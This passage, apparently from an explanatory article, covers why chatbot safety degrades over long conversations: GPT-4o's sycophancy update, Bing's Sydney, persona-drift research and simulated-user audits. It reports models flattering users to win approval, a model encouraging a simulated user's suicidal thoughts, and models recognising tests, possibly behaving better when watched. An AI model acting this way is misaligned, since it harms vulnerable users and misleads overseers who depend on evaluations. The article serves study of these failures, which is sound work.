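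| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company hadn't yet made their work part of its release process. The expert testers didn't identify sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and happy users and released the update, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

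The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because people often enjoy agreement and praise. In the week of the Sydney stories, Microsoft reported that testers had given 71% of Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs up. That figure is similarly misleading, because an average rating can stay high even when a few conversations go terribly wrong, or when an agreeable answer encourages a bad decision that the user later regrets.

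OpenAI recognised the problem within two days. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block future launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### People in crisis

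Long conversations can also weaken protection for people in crisis. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025 after what the company called "recent heartbreaking cases", says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

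OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the problem was real, since a company has little reason to invent such a fault. But OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how long it took.

Some dangerous conversations contain no forbidden request. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity could reinforce the belief, though each of its sentences might pass a filter. Microsoft's response to Sydney, ending conversations after five messages, would work poorly here because cutting off someone in distress could itself do harm.

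### Why a conversation goes wrong

Developers and researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may be at work in the same conversation.

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, and text that has been hostile so far tends to continue that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has a 1% chance of being hostile after a friendly reply and a 90% chance after a hostile one. If hₙ is the chance that reply n is hostile, then:

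hₙ₊₁ = 0.01 × (1 − hₙ) + 0.9 × hₙ

The chance is 1% at the first reply, 4% at the fifth and about 9% at the thirtieth. A test using only single messages would measure 1%.

Training may also favour short exchanges. For example, the attacks Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022 mostly lasted one to four turns. A model trained on conversations like these has learned little about what to do at turn 80, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. This explanation fits OpenAI's observation about long conversations, but the company didn't say how long its safety-training conversations were.

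The system prompt shrinks as a share of the model's input. If the standing instructions take up 500 words, they make up half of a 1,000-word conversation (counting the instructions) but 0.5% of one with 100,000 words. A small share needn't mean a small influence, because a language model gives some words more weight than others through a calculation called "attention". If each word of the instructions gets w times the weight of any other word, then:

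instructions' share of attention = 500w / (500w + other words)

With w = 10, the share falls from 91% to about 5% over the same range. Giving the instructions priority helps, but in this simple calculation a long enough conversation still dilutes them. Research from 2024 found a similar effect in real models, which drifted noticeably from a character described in the system prompt within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt declined.

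The last mechanism is that training may reward the user's approval. OpenAI's April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Put simply:

reward = quality score + λ × approval

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns a higher reward when λ, the weight on approval, is below 0.5, and the flattering one does when λ is above 0.5. OpenAI believes the new reward, combined with other changes that had looked beneficial individually, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, the company said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

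The cause of Sydney's behaviour is less certain. Working from a leaked document, Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on a system prompt, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences. He also noted an instruction that replies should be "interesting, entertaining and engaging".

### Measuring drift

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study done partly at Anthropic, looked for drift inside the model. It started from the idea that training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, out of the many it learned to voice in pre-training. The study covered three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3.

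They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, for 1,200 answers. The researchers recorded the model's activations and calculated:

assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations in other roles

They could then measure where any reply lay on this axis, with higher positions closer to the usual assistant. The axis seems to affect behaviour as well as reflect it, because pushing the activations towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when told to play a harmful character.

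To study drift, the researchers had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The conversations covered four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. The researchers invented five users for each subject and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per subject. They repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user, and people read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

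All three chatbots stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations about emotional problems and about AI's possible self-awareness. Nobody was attempting a jailbreak. The chatbots had no system prompt, so diluted instructions can't explain the drift.

The results are partial evidence against the idea that a model just continues in its own earlier tone. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. Practical questions tended to bring a model back towards the assistant character, which may be why Roose got sensible advice about rakes in the middle of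 the chatbot's declaration of love. But users also respond to the model's replies. Someone who gets an intimate reply may write something more intimate back, so the user and the model can still move each other further away from the assistant character.

Drift doesn't always lead to harm. In a separate experiment, the researchers opened conversations with a role and a harmless question, then asked a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, which suggests that this distance explained about 15% to 27% of the differences in harmfulness. The role also matters, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

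Some conversations went badly. In one, Qwen told a simulated user whose family was worried, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts instead of recognising an emergency.

The researchers then tried a repair called "activation capping". Whenever a reply's position p on the axis falls below a chosen minimum τ, the software moves it back up:

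new activations = old activations + (τ − p) × axis

Capping along the axis cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character, and it did not lower the models' combined performance on four tests of ability. The evidence for ordinary conversation is only a few replayed examples, in which capped models stayed supportive, questioned delusions and suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages, though a real user might have responded differently to the better replies.

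Lu and colleagues simulated all of their users, and none of the models they tested was among the most capable or used step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that such drift can happen without an attack, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to people using ChatGPT or Claude.

### Simulated users and auditing agents

Testers now use simulated users to look for these failures. A widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing what to investigate. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the chatbot under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point and try a different message. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allowed up to 30 auditor turns and drew on the 181 seed instructions that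 came with Petri's second version.

The judge can score more than rule-breaking. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviour in models, ran 106 Petri scenarios three times on each model and scored the transcripts for "unprompted bizarre behavior", among other things. A chatbot that declared its love to a user shopping for a rake would presumably have scored highly on this measure. However, the test conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and Microsoft's problems arose in sessions of 15 questions or more.

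The length of an audit can change its result. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared versions of GPT-4.1 further trained on ordinary chats, with and without a filter meant to remove examples likely to cause misbehaviour. On a ten-point scale of concerning behaviour, the filtered version scored 0.04 points better than the unfiltered one in audits of up to 30 turns, but 0.05 points worse in audits of up to 10. Differences this small could easily be noise, but a developer who ran only the short audits would have had no reason to keep the filter.

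Developers test how models respond to self-harm in both single messages and conversations. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its latest models responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single requests that involved clear risk, and refused less than 0.1% of harmless ones. Single-message tests can't detect the weakening that OpenAI had described a few months earlier, which takes many messages to appear.

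OpenAI updated GPT-5 that October to handle sensitive conversations better. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in conversations about emotional dependence. OpenAI also put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. The company wrote its own tests and used models to grade the answers, although outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 of them. OpenAI says it created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health with this update, and the earlier 50% score suggests how badly a recent model can do on a harm that its developer has only begun to measure.

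*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared conversations held through ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with ones held through its API, the connection software uses to reach a model directly. The results differed greatly. Most automated tests use the API, so they may not show how the chatbot people use behaves. In the chat interface, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, but the researchers still found substantial problems in updated models. Two conversations with nearly the same overall score could also develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average may hide a conversation that gets steadily worse.

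Developers can also study real conversations. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. If each of them had one conversation a week and ChatGPT handled 99% of those conversations well, 12,000 people a week would still get a bad response.

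### Current models

The latest published results show progress, with some steps backwards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red teams. The improvement extends to serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes earlier updates, from May, meant to detect risk that builds up gradually.

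Anthropic's results vary by subject. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on mental health. In multi-turn tests, the newer model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. In automated audits, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. These audits cover many kinds of misconduct, including cooperation with misuse, so a good overall score doesn't rule out a failure like Sydney's.

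In June, Anthropic changed its system prompt to improve how its models handle suicide and self-harm. Long conversations dilute the system prompt, so a fix made there needs testing at turn 100 as well as at turn 1.

### When the model recognises a test

A simulated conversation may contain clues that it isn't real, such as an implausible story or a user who writes like a language model. If the chatbot behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

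Anthropic examines a model's internal state during audits to check whether it is treating the situation as a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs of this were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

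We can work out how much it might matter. If s is the share of tests that the model recognises, then:

measured failure rate = s × rate in recognised tests + (1 − s) × rate in the others

Suppose the measured failure rate is 1%, and the model recognises 43% of the tests and never fails in those. The rate in the other tests is then 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%, so the measured rate is too low by less than half, which is tolerable for many purposes. But the recognised tests may not be spread evenly across topics. If the model recognised 95% of the test conversations about suicide, its failure rate in the other 5% could be 20 times the rate measured for that topic. The 43% may also be too low, because it counts only cases where Anthropic's tools found the connection.

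OpenAI has a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes reasons about how it will be graded. In September, OpenAI revised the model's system card to caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

One response is to make the tests more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from a transcript of a real session and has the auditor continue it for several turns, so the auditor doesn't have to invent a situation from scratch. The researchers developed the method for AI agents that do tasks, but it could also suit long personal conversations if users agreed to the use of their transcripts.

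Another approach is to release a model to a few people first and watch closely. OpenAI did this in 2026 with an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed, so the company paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Microsoft's trial in India could have served the same purpose if someone had acted on Gupta's post.
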